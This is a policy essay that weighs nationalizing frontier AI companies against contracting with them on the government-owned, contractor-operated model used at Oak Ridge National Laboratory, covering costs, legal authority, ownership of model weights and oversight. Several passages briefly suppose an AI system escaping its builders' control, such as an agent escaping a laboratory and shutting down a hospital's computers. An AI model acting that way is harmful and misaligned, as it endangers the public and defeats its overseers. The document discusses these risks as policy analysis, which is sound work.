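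Gibbons similarly contrasts American presidents with the heads of AI companies. A president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters elect presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers may refuse an unlawful order. The head of an AI company answers to investors and has no democratic mandate. Gibbons concludes that every developer needs outside oversight and binding regulation, which is less drastic than public ownership.

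Ackerman sees nationalization as a question of sovereignty. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and cites predictions by their own researchers, one of whom put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He also objects to Anthropic's influence on its own regulation. By his account, a bill the company supports would have regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

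The trouble with moving this power to the government is that the president would most likely end up with it. Many of the checks that Aschenbrenner relies on work because a president needs other people, such as generals who can refuse orders and clerks who can leak documents. Enough advanced AI could do much of their work, so a president who commanded it would need fewer people to agree. Aschenbrenner raises this danger about company executives, who he thinks could use such systems to overthrow the government. The danger is at least as great with a president, who already commands the army.

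When Anthropic kept its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance, the Pentagon cut off the company's contract and designated it a "supply chain risk". Courts found the designation unlawful, according to Gibbons. Anthropic was asking for more restraint than the government was, and it could go to court because it was a separate organisation. The managers of a government-owned laboratory might have objected to the same order, but the government could have replaced them without facing a lawsuit from the laboratory.

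People who have proposed national AI projects have tried to divide control over them. Aschenbrenner suggests Senate confirmation for key officials, since even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project. Belfield discusses AI chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had each approved it with a cryptographic signature. If one of those parties were an allied government, a president could not start the run alone. But the president could still misuse an existing model unless similar controls applied to its weights.

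### Who gets the money

Another argument for public ownership concerns wealth. Schneier and Sanders want the most important models to serve the public, carry no advertising, and be trained on properly licensed data. They would split OpenAI and Anthropic in two. Research and product development would become something like the national laboratories, while local or regional bodies would run the data centers as public utilities, like water or electricity. Public laboratories would also avoid some of the duplicate training runs that rival companies pay for.

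Schneier and Sanders regard AGI as a fanciful goal, and their plan would direct the laboratories' staff towards useful AI instead. Nationalization in this form would therefore end a Manhattan Project for AGI, even though the state would own everything. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, but none of those countries had to take over a company the size of OpenAI.

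The government could also take part of the profits without running the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for public ownership of half of each large AI company. In the first half of 2026, Trump administration officials reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or a cut of the profits. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) describes both and argues against all such plans. It calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and counts equity stakes and profit-sharing as "soft" nationalization, which is a broader definition of "soft" than the one based on growing government control.

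Thierer's main objection is that nobody can pick the winning models and business plans in advance. Companies find them by trying many different ones, most of which customers reject. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support, and they would be tempted to protect the ones they had chosen. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. A tax would raise money from every profitable developer without making the government a shareholder in some of them. It would also avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a regulator loses dividends by delaying a dangerous product.

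Thierer's argument is weaker where companies spend enormous sums to build very similar products. Schneier and Sanders claim that leading models are already close to commodities and lose their value within months as newer ones appear. If so, competition might produce less variety than Thierer supposes. But competition also lowers prices, and a single national developer would have little reason to do the same.

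Secrecy would be another drawback. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that countries gain most from a general technology when ordinary businesses and public services learn to use it. A closed military project would slow that spread and make people suspicious. They point to civilian nuclear power, which by their count killed only eleven people in the United States over seventy years but lost public trust partly because of its association with weapons.

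They still want a large national programme, modelled on the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian-led. It would fund safety research, energy, education and technical approaches that companies neglect. Aschenbrenner also expects civilian AI to flourish once the most dangerous period has passed, much as Boeing went from building bombers to building the 707 airliner. The two sides disagree about the years before then. If ordinary companies could not use the best models during that time, the economy might be slow to benefit from even an impressive AGI project.

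### Winning a race with China

For the commission and many advocates of a national project, the deciding argument is that China might build AGI first. This argument holds only if AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, China has a serious chance of winning, and a government project would improve America's odds.

The evidence that China is racing is now somewhat stronger than the commission's report suggested, though still indirect. Harris and Harris cite a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, which is about $137 billion at the exchange rate they use, or about $275 billion after allowing for lower Chinese prices. By comparison, American cloud companies planned to spend around $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone. Harris and Harris also cite reports that the developer DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports and that Communist Party officials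 were screening its potential investors. This evidence suggests that the Chinese government regards AI as strategically important, but it does not show that Beijing has a programme to build superintelligence.

A government project could help America by pooling chips and talent and speeding up permits for power plants. Chessen and Martell doubt that America should choose to compete this way. China is good at giant construction projects, and it planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. America's advantage lies more in its companies and its access to the best chips, and a centralized building race might make less use of those companies.

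The more serious objection is that a race to superintelligence could provoke an attack. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would let America dominate China, China has a strong motive to stop the project before it finishes, perhaps by force. And a system powerful enough to overwhelm a rival state might also escape its builders' control.

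Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reached a related conclusion the same year in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predicted a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which major powers deter each other from bidding for dominance by threatening sabotage. Sabotage might start with a cyberattack on a training run and escalate to a missile strike on a data center. One large, well-known national facility would be a convenient target.

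Harris and Harris accept the danger but deny that it is specific to government projects. They expect China to steal the weights and wreck the equipment of any private company that came close to superintelligence. This reply has some force, since Chinese military leaders worried about an American superintelligence would not be much reassured by private ownership. But Harris and Harris also recommend offensive operations against Chinese AI projects from the start, which would surely increase the risk.

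Still, public direction would change what China could reasonably infer. A company may be building a model to sell software, but a programme that Congress funded to win a race would leave little doubt about its purpose. On the other hand, a government, unlike a company, can make binding promises to another government. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project develop ways to verify an international agreement and keep a team ready for high-stakes diplomacy. A national project's effect on the likelihood of war would probably depend on whether its leaders used that team.

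Belfield ranked private, national and US-led allied projects on seven qualities. He put the national project first for security but last for avoiding hostile competition, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. The allied project came first on everything except security, where it was second, and feasibility, where it was last. When the ranks are added up, the private and national projects tie at 16 and the allied project scores 10 (lower is better). The tie illustrates that a national project exchanges some dangers for others, though the ranks are one researcher's judgments and their sum is not a good basis for choosing a policy.

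Allies also have bargaining power. The Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, so a project that excluded them would depend on countries with no stake in its success. Belfield would prefer to model the project on the F-35 fighter program, in which allied governments paid different amounts for different levels of access and industrial work. He acknowledges that the F-35 became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

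### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to nationalizing AI because there was almost nothing to nationalize in 1942. The Mint opinion article *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* notes that "the U.S. government initiated and oversaw the entire enterprise." Companies did much of the work, but they joined a government programme to make something for which the government was the only customer.

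In AI, by contrast, the main developers, intellectual property and investment were in the private sector, as Poneman (2024) observed in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* before the commission reported. An opinion article about the Genesis Mission in the South China Morning Post made the point more harshly, saying that America had gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant".

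This objection does not show that the government should stay out. Aschenbrenner expects the state to step in once officials understand what AI can do, and he notes that it was slow to take the bomb seriously too. Early in fission research, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant. Aschenbrenner also offers a better comparison than the bomb, the B-29 bomber, which Boeing developed with the military in a wartime programme that cost more than the Manhattan Project. Boeing remained a private company.

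Government ownership would be harder to achieve for frontier AI than it was for the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the government could build new plants for a new purpose and own them from the start, whereas an American president who wanted to own frontier AI today would first have to deal with its current owners.

### The price of buying the companies

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts normally measure compensation by fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. For a listed company, the share price is the obvious starting point.

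On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier AI developer with a public share price. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) put its value at about $1.3 trillion at the end of that day, or $1.8 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that employees and others could still acquire through options and similar rights.

Other reports gave different totals mainly because they used different share prices. At the closing price of $97.17, a value of $1.8 trillion implies about 18.5 billion shares. At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth about $1.5 trillion, the figure in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the opening price of $111.50, they were worth a little over $2 trillion, which matches Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A government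 that took the whole company would owe something for the options as well as the existing shares, so at the closing price it would probably owe between $1.3 trillion and $1.8 trillion.

OpenAI is still private. The Paypers reports that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, not counting the new money. The company hoped investors would accept that figure, and a court might arrive at a different one, but it is good enough for a rough estimate.

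The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. Consumer prices have risen roughly eighteenfold since then, so that is about $36 billion in today's money.

| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, closing price on November 19, 2026 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| OpenAI, reported target valuation | $1.25 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Both companies | $2.55 trillion | $3.05 trillion |
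| Manhattan Project in today's dollars | $36 billion | $36 billion |
| Companies' price as a multiple of the Manhattan Project | about 71 | about 85 |

Adjusting for inflation arguably understates the scale of the Manhattan Project, because the economy was much smaller then. Chessen and Martell calculate that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took about 0.4 percent of national output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. Even at that rate, buying the two companies would cost as much as 25 to 30 years of such a programme.

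The total excludes Google, Meta and xAI, which also train frontier models. Google's AI work is part of a much larger company, so the government would have to separate it or buy the rest of the company too. The total also excludes any premium needed to persuade shareholders to sell willingly. A 25 percent premium on Anthropic's lower valuation would add $325 billion, nine times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

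The price of a takeover is also unstable. Anthropic's shares reached $115 on their first day before closing at $97.17, a difference of about $330 billion in the company's fully diluted value. A president could not lower the price by announcing a takeover and waiting for the shares to fall, because courts generally disregard changes in value caused by the government's own plan.

The government would get a valuable business for the purchase price. But Anthropic's adjusted operating income was only $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU. If the government borrowed $1.3 trillion at 4 percent, it would owe $52 billion a year in interest. Profits may grow enough to cover that, but the share price already reflects shareholders' expectation of growth.

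Schneier and Sanders would avoid most of this expense by waiting for the companies to fail. If Anthropic's shares became nearly worthless, the government could buy its laboratories for a small fraction of today's price. They wrote in August 2026, when investors had become nervous about AI. Three months later, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Their condition is far from being met for now, but markets could still turn, and the Nasdaq index had already fallen by more than 11 percent since early October.

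Ackerman proposes nationalizing AI without paying the owners. He rejects the model France used in the 1980s, when it compensated the owners of the industries it nationalized. He would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. But in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and in 1953 Congress let the act's original powers to requisition property lapse. Even if Congress passed a new law authorizing seizure, the Constitution would still require the government to pay the owners.

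Anthropic's ownership has also spread beyond its founders and early backers. Index funds, which hold many people's retirement savings, could buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of 2026, according to an estimate in the Khaleej Times. Nvidia, AMD and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought shares in a private sale, so a government that seized the company without payment would take property from the suppliers whose chips it needed.

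### Why a contract is more likely

A contract would let the government direct the work without buying out the shareholders. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $33 billion a year at that rate. A government that paid the company that much each year would take about 40 years to spend the lower purchase price. This comparison understates the cost of contracting a little, since Anthropic is growing fast and would want more money each year, but the gap is very large.

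Private investors would also keep paying for most of the growth. Harris and Harris point out that cloud companies' planned spending for 2025 was already almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. They suggest that the government pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund. Investors would receive profits from any models the project could safely sell. If several developers merged, they might divide that revenue according to their market values at the time. Harris and Harris admit that this could give the largest companies undue influence over the rules.

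Interviews with energy, defence and security specialists provide another reason to expect the government to use contractors. Most of the specialists, including people inside the government, doubted that officials could run an AI project well from day to day. They would limit the government to high-level supervision and to monitoring security, control and the chain of command.

Government ownership would not guarantee that the staff stayed. Engineers can resign, and a buyout would turn their shares into cash when the government took over. Anthropic's seven founders together owned shares worth about $150 billion at the offer price, and the listing was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires. Under Schneier and Sanders's proposal, those who stayed would earn a civil service salary. Some would accept that for the sake of the mission, but a contractor could keep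 paying the others what its competitors pay.

If a company refused to cooperate, the government might still prefer a compulsory contract to a purchase. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act appears to let the president control the distribution of scarce supplies and make companies accept contracts for national defence. She adds that lawyers dispute how far the president could use these powers without approval from Congress or the courts. Compulsion would also be a bad way to get people to produce original research.

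A purchase is still possible. Aschenbrenner recalls that Congress approved spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks during the Covid pandemic. The same share of GDP today would be roughly the price of OpenAI and Anthropic together. A frightening enough AI incident might produce a similar response. Experts also disagree about how involved the government should be. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* reports wide disagreement among six professional forecasters and five policy experts whom the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy brought together to consider the government's role in advanced AI.

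In an emergency, the need for speed would favour hiring the developers, who already have the staff, chips and working models. The government could hire them at once and settle ownership later. It might ask for title to a particular model's weights, which would cost far less than buying the company that trained it. If Schneier and Sanders are right that models lose their value within months, the government would soon need the company to build another.

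## How a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory works

A government could direct an AGI project without buying a developer by using a management and operating contract. Private organisations run most of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories under contracts of this kind.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is a convenient example because its operator publishes the contract. The operator, UT-Battelle, is a nonprofit company owned by the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a research organisation. The published text of the laboratory's *ORNL Prime Contract* runs through Modification 1376, so anyone checking who owns what would need the current version.

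### From munitions plants to atomic bombs

These contracts follow the financial pattern of the munitions plants of the Second World War. Congress authorized emergency money for munitions on July 1, 1940. The government reimbursed the manufacturers' costs and could audit their accounts.

The Manhattan Project used this arrangement for work that no company had done before. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. At Oak Ridge, Union Carbide ran a plant that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, and Tennessee Eastman ran another that enriched it with electromagnets. The University of California ran Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

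DuPont's terms were unusual. Critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War, so it accepted a profit of one dollar and gave up any patent rights. In return, the government agreed to cover its losses and liabilities. When DuPont left Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over as operator and the reactors stayed where they were.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the arrangement permanent. It gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material in the United States, no matter who had produced it. The commission also owned the plants that made the material, apart from small research facilities, and could hire companies to run them. Congress later relaxed these rules, letting companies own reactors from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964. The laboratory contracts passed to the Department of Energy when Congress created it in 1977.

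### The rules for these contracts

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for US government purchasing. In the version in force in March 2026, *Subpart 17.6* defines a management and operating contract as an agreement to operate, maintain or support a research, development, production or testing establishment on the government's behalf. The establishment must be "Government-owned or -controlled" and mainly devoted to the agency's major programmes. Because control is enough, the government could use such a contract for a data center it leased, so the contract alone would not prove that the state owned the site.

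The numbering is confusing because the government began rewriting the FAR in 2025. The rewrite, reproduced in *FAR Overhaul*, moves these contracts to Subpart 17.7. In *PF 2026-01 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 17* (2025), the Department of Energy told its contracting offices to use the rewrite from November 3, 2025. But the department's rules for laboratory contracts still cited the old number in early 2026, as CustomsMobile's *970.0100 Scope of part* shows. In September 2026 the council that maintains the FAR proposed a permanent version, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026). The council gave no date for a final rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

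One change could matter to an AI project. The old text lists four signs of a management and operating contract:

- The work has to use facilities that the government owns or controls.
- The government needs an unusually close relationship with the contractor and its staff, for example on safety and security.
- The work is at least substantially separate from the contractor's other business.
- The work is closely tied to the agency's mission and will continue for a long time.

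A frontier developer would have trouble meeting the requirement for separate work, since it would probably use the same engineers and training methods for its government and commercial models. The new text omits the list containing this requirement, as shown in a law firm's side-by-side comparison, Schwabe's *Part 17* (2025). An agency following the new text might therefore find it easier to hire such a developer.

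Both versions forbid an agency to use these contracts to let the operator supervise government employees, exercise police powers or decide basic government policy. A company running an AGI laboratory could train a model, but officials would have to decide whether to share it with allies.

The Pentagon would need a different contract. Under *Subpart 217.6* of its own purchasing rules, the FAR's provisions on management and operating contracts do not apply to it. The Army has contractors run most of its active ammunition plants, so a Pentagon project could still be government-owned and contractor-operated, but without the Energy Department's standard terms.

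### Choosing an operator

The head of the agency must authorize a management and operating contract in writing and may not delegate the decision. The Department of Energy asked for proposals for Oak Ridge on April 12, 1999, according to its *Section A* (1999). It chose to negotiate with bidders instead of opening sealed bids, which allowed it to weigh their management plans as well as their price. Two organisations bid, according to HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts. UT-Battelle won in October 1999 and took over from Lockheed Martin the following April.

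The original term was five years. The department has extended it five times, most recently to March 31, 2030, so UT-Battelle will have run the laboratory for thirty years after a single competition.

The FAR requires a review at least every five years. Officials must consider whether a new operator could meaningfully improve performance or cost, how much disruption a change would cause, and whether qualified bidders are likely to come forward. The regulation states that the government often has little power to replace an operator, because the work needs rare expertise and continuity. It therefore directs officials to take extraordinary care before awarding the contract.

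The government would have serious difficulty replacing the contractor at an AI laboratory. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and the one that won the contract would soon know far more than its rivals about the laboratory's software and data. After five years, the government might have no practical alternative to that company, even if it owned all the machines.

### Costs and fees

The government reimburses what the operator spends on approved work, including salaries, electricity, equipment and supplies. The contract defines which expenses qualify. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Section J* (2024), a staffing appendix, covers personnel costs.

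UT-Battelle promises its "best efforts" and does not guarantee a scientific result. If an experiment costs twice as much as expected, the government pays the extra cost or stops the work. This arrangement would suit an AGI project, because no company could honestly promise to deliver AGI at a fixed price.

The operator earns a separate fee. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Contract with the Department of Energy* (2023) lists the amounts available up to March 2025. The table shows these amounts after a 2 percent discount that applied until 2015.

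| Period | Maximum fee for a full year | Maximum for the period |
|---|---|---|
| February 2000 to March 2005 | $6.9 million | $34.4 million |
| April 2005 to March 2010 | $10.7 million | $53.5 million |
| April 2010 to March 2015 | $11.2 million | $55.8 million |
| April 2015 to March 2020 | $11.5 million | $57.5 million |
| April 2020 to March 2025 | $14.9 million | $74.5 million |

UT-Battelle's fees total about $276 million over 25 years, not counting $778,000 for two extra pieces of work. The contractor received a fixed fee of $3.5 million for its first eight months. Since then the fee has depended on how well the department thinks the contractor performed each year.

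These are small sums for running a large laboratory. Huotari (2020), in *For members*, an article on a local news site, valued the 2020 extension at up to $8 billion. UT-Battelle's maximum fee would be less than 1 percent of that.

The fee does not change when costs differ from the estimate, so an operator neither profits from overspending nor keeps any savings.

A nonprofit that exists to run a laboratory can accept a modest fee, but $14.9 million would be trivial to a frontier developer. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned that much revenue about every four hours. A developer might still accept the contract out of patriotism or to gain access to government computing and data. Otherwise, it would probably demand a much larger fee or the right to sell what it built.

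### Who sets the work

UT-Battelle must do what the department's contracting officer directs within the scope of the contract. The statement of work sets out the laboratory's mission, which includes materials science, energy technology, nuclear security and high-performance computing. The Department of Energy's contract for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (*Section C*) likewise has its operator carry out missions and programmes "assigned by" the department.

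The operator has some influence over the mission. It helps prepare a ten-year plan, but the plan must reflect the view of the laboratory's future held by the department's Office of Science. The department also sets performance expectations every year (Huotari, 2020, *UT-Battelle gets five-year extension to manage ORNL*). Federal rules let laboratory directors spend a small part of the budget on research their own scientists propose.

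Suppose the department wants better materials for fusion reactors. It approves the work and provides a budget. UT-Battelle chooses the researchers, who design the experiments and decide which alloys to test first. If the results are disappointing, the department can stop the work, but UT-Battelle cannot use the money and the laboratory to make car batteries for a private customer. It can do research for outside customers only with the department's approval.

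The government therefore has a strong claim under the purpose test, which depends on who may decide what a facility is for. The FAR supports that claim because it requires the contract to give the government broad rights to be involved in technical and managerial decisions. But officials may not use those rights much, because the contractor's scientists usually understand the work better.

### Staff and a change of operator

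The scientists at Oak Ridge work for UT-Battelle, so civil service pay scales do not apply to them, though the department limits which salary costs it will reimburse.

When the operator changes, most of the staff normally stay. A researcher might work for one company on Friday and another on Monday, at the same desk with the same equipment. Senior managers are more likely to leave, since bidders for the contract usually propose their own leadership team.

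The contracts include terms for a change of operator. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Appendix* (2005) for Oak Ridge covers severance pay, replacement employers and credit for past service. Under federal cost rules, the government will not reimburse severance pay for a worker who moves to the new operator on substantially equal terms and keeps credit for past service.

This arrangement would be harder to copy at an AI laboratory, where engineers who held shares in their old employer might choose to move to its commercial work instead. The government could require that a separate subsidiary employ everyone at the laboratory, but it could not stop them from resigning.

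### Who pays for an accident

Companies were reluctant to run nuclear facilities if one accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which allows the Energy Department to indemnify its contractors. If an accident at a covered facility injures the public, the government pays the claims, even if the operator's mistake caused the accident. The government pays up to a limit, which Congress set at $10 billion in 2005 and tied to inflation.

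The operator still has reason to be careful. The department can fine it for breaking nuclear safety rules, although a nonprofit's fines may not exceed its fees for a year. The operator could also lose the contract after a bad accident.

No equivalent law covers a harmful AI system. If an agent escaped from a government laboratory and shut down a hospital's computers, the Price-Anderson Act would not cover the hospital's losses, because it deals only with nuclear incidents. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets certain agencies protect defence contractors against unusually hazardous risks. An agency could use it for an AI project, but the contractor would have to negotiate the protection. Developers would very likely ask for it before agreeing to train a system that the government considered dangerous.

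### Inventions and software

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which Congress later extended to laboratories like Oak Ridge, lets a nonprofit operator take ownership of inventions its employees make with federal money.

For example, if a chemist at the laboratory invents a better battery electrode, UT-Battelle reports the invention to the department and can choose to own the patent. It may then license the electrode to a battery company, but must put most of the remaining income back into research and education at the laboratory. The government keeps a free, irrevocable licence to use the invention anywhere in the world, or to have a contractor use it on its behalf. If nobody puts the invention to practical use, the government can in some circumstances require UT-Battelle to license it to someone who will.

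There are two exceptions. The government may keep title to inventions from nuclear weapons and naval reactor work. It also owns inventions by default when the operator is a large for-profit company, though the department can waive its rights and often has. Most frontier developers are for-profit companies, so they would begin with a weaker claim to their inventions than UT-Battelle.

Software follows different rules. Under the department's standard terms for laboratories, the government owns technical data and software that the operator first produces under the contract. The operator can ask the department for permission to claim copyright in a program and sell licences for it. If the department agrees, the government can still copy and modify the program for its own purposes, but it generally may not distribute the program to the public until a five-year period ends. The department can extend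 that period twice.

The standard terms also let the department require an outgoing operator to transfer its laboratory patents, licences and royalty accounts to the next operator or to the government. UT-Battelle could therefore lose the battery patent when it leaves, which makes its title less permanent than ordinary private property.

### Where model weights would fit

In 1946 Congress could give the government title to fissile material because the law identified a physical substance. The Atomic Energy Commission owned plutonium regardless of which company had made it. No comparable law covers model weights, so their ownership would depend on the contract and ordinary intellectual property law.

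The Atomic Energy Act also restricts information about nuclear weapons, even when it comes from a private researcher. If a model's weights contained usable details of a bomb design, the government might be able to stop the developer from sharing them, but this would not give the government ownership of the weights.

A developer might patent a new training method, but the resulting weights are a list of numbers, which is probably not an invention. Copyright in the weights is also doubtful, because US law requires a human author and an automated process sets their values.

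The government has a better argument under the standard terms on technical data. They define technical data as recorded scientific or technical information in any form, and a file of model weights seems to fit. If so, a model the operator trained from scratch under the contract would belong to the government by default. The operator could ask for permission to claim copyright, but permission would be of little use if courts found that copyright didn't protect the weights.

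However, a developer would be unlikely to start from scratch. It might instead bring an existing commercial model to the laboratory and spend six months training it further on classified data. Because it developed the original model at private expense, it would normally keep ownership of it and restrict how the government used it. But the further training might slightly change almost every number in the file, and then nobody could separate the government's part of the new model from the company's.

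Standard federal software terms keep a company's restrictions in place on any part of a new program that incorporates its original code. A court that applied the same idea to weights might find that the restrictions covered the whole new model. The government could reply that the operator first produced these particular weights under the contract. Both arguments are reasonable, and a judge would have to apply a rule for program code to weights, which do not divide into lines of code.

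One way around this is to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how a model behaves without altering the original file. The government could own the adapter while the company kept the base model. But the adapter would be useless without the base model, so the government would still depend on the company's licence.

Even if a frontier developer kept title to its model, the government's usual licence could worry it, because a right to use something on the government's behalf can include a right to give it to another contractor. A rival developer that received the weights this way might learn a great deal from them. The original developer would therefore want strict limits on who could hold a copy, and the government would want to be sure that it could keep the model running if the developer withdrew.

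The general federal rules on data are also changing. In September 2026 the council that maintains the FAR proposed adopting much of the Pentagon's approach, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Under that approach, the government's rights depend largely on who paid for the work. If both sides paid, the government can typically use the result for its own purposes but not commercially, and gains unlimited rights after five years. Since AI models lose commercial value quickly, a developer might not mind losing exclusive rights to an old one. The Energy Department has its own terms for its laboratories, so the proposal would probably matter more to a project in a company's data center.

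A contract could avoid most of these disputes by naming the owner of the weights before training begins. It would also need to cover copies, later versions, and smaller models that the company trains on the government model's answers. Otherwise the company could return the weights at the end of the contract and still have models with many of the same capabilities.

### The record on oversight

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the Energy Department's contract management on its high-risk list in 1990. The list covers programmes especially vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement. Much of the department's contract management has been on it since.

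GAO found that the department had few officials to oversee contracts worth billions of dollars. Many work statements were too vague for officials to hold contractors to specific results. Auditors also found it hard to compare scientific output with cost, because basic research has uncertain goals and timetables. They doubted that the fees gave contractors enough reason to save money. They had earlier criticised the Army for poor cost comparisons at its contractor-run ammunition plants.

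Some parts of the department have a better record than others. In 2009 GAO dropped the Office of Science, which oversees Oak Ridge National Laboratory and most of the department's open scientific research, from this part of the list because its management had improved. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons and the office that cleans up old nuclear sites stayed on it. A secret AGI project with enormous construction costs would have more in common with the weapons sites than with an open laboratory, so the weapons sites' record is probably the better guide to how such a project would be managed.

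Security has failed at contractor-run sites too. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Oak Ridge. They reached the outside of the building that stored highly enriched uranium and painted slogans on it before a guard stopped them. The department's inspector general found that security equipment was broken and that federal officials had relied too heavily on what contractors told them. Hackers who copied model weights would leave no such visible evidence, so officials who relied on a contractor's reports might never learn of the theft.

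This history weakens the case for having companies do an AGI project's daily work while officials supervise, the arrangement many of Harris and Harris's interviewees preferred. The Energy Department has divided the work in roughly that way for decades, and it has struggled most with monitoring. Monitoring an AI project would be harder, because the government would need people who could judge whether a training run was safe, and AI developers pay such people very well.

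The government also bears the long-term costs of what it owns. Decades after DuPont left Hanford, estimates for cleaning up the site range from $364 billion to $589 billion. If an AI project failed, the government could be left with power plants and outdated chips, though not radioactive waste.

### The same terms for an AI laboratory

An agency could apply the Oak Ridge terms to an AI laboratory with surprisingly few changes on paper.

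| | At Oak Ridge | At an AI laboratory on similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The government owns the land and most buildings | The government owns or leases a data center |
| Chips | The government owns most of its supercomputers, but a company may supply and own some | The government buys the chips, or the developer installs its own |
| Weights | No specific rule; the terms on data and software apply | The government probably owns a model trained from scratch; the developer keeps any model it brings |
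| Staff | UT-Battelle employs them, and most would stay under a new operator | The developer or a subsidiary employs them, and many might leave with it |
| Tasking | The department assigns the work and UT-Battelle chooses the methods | The agency approves training runs and uses; the developer designs the models |

The site would be the easiest part. The department has land, guards and experience with high-security buildings, though getting electricity there might take years.

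Hanford's reactors ran for decades, but a developer may want to replace its chips after a few years. The government would have to keep buying new ones or let the developer supply them, as AMD agreed to do for new machines at Oak Ridge. A laboratory could therefore start with government-owned chips and come to depend on privately owned ones without any formal decision to change the ownership model.

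The model weights would be the hardest asset to keep in one place. If UT-Battelle stopped running Oak Ridge, it could not take the buildings with it, but a departing AI developer could have a copy of the model on its own servers, and its engineers would remember how they trained it. The government would need records of every copy and a right to inspect the developer's other data centers.

Employing the staff through a separate subsidiary would be closest to current practice. It would make clear who worked for the project and prevent the developer from charging the government for commercial work. But it would cut the laboratory off from the parent company's latest methods, which are a large part of what the government would be paying for. The agency would probably have to let some people and ideas move between the laboratory and the parent company.

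The government would need to specify the work in more detail than it does at Oak Ridge. The old Oak Ridge contract has a clause on a "Work Authorization System", listed in the Department of Energy's *Section H*. An AI project's version could require separate approval for each large training run. The developer might propose the run's size and data, and officials would approve, change or refuse the proposal. They would then decide who could use the finished model and for what. If officials approved only an annual budget and left those decisions to the developer, the government could own the whole site and still have a weak claim that it set the project's purpose.

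## When US law treats a contractor as the government

Companies have run American government plants, laboratories and ships for decades, so US courts and regulators have often had to decide whether a contractor counts as part of the government. Their answers depend on the law in dispute. For example, a company can be treated as a private business for state taxes and as an agent of the United States in a lawsuit over an accident.

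### State taxes on atomic laboratories

States may not tax the federal government, a rule that dates from 1819. New Mexico tried to tax three contractors at the atomic laboratories there, and in 1975 the federal government sued to stop it. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the dispute in *United States v. New Mexico* (1982).

The companies were about as close to the government as private firms get. Sandia Corporation, then a subsidiary of the manufacturer Western Electric, ran Sandia Laboratories and did only federally sponsored research. It took no fee, and its only property was $1,000 in US bonds. The Zia Company maintained the Los Alamos laboratory for its costs plus a fixed fee, and a Zia subsidiary did construction work there. When Sandia or Zia bought equipment, they paid with Treasury money from a special bank account, and title passed directly from the seller to the government.

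New Mexico taxed business receipts at 4 percent and charged the same rate on the use of goods bought in other states. If Sandia bought a $1 million machine in Texas, the tax would be $40,000. The federal government would pay it, because it covered Sandia's expenses.

The justices ruled unanimously for New Mexico. They held that a contractor is immune from state tax only if it and the government "cannot realistically be viewed as separate entities", at least in the activity the state is taxing. It made no difference that the government would end up paying the tax or that it owned the equipment.

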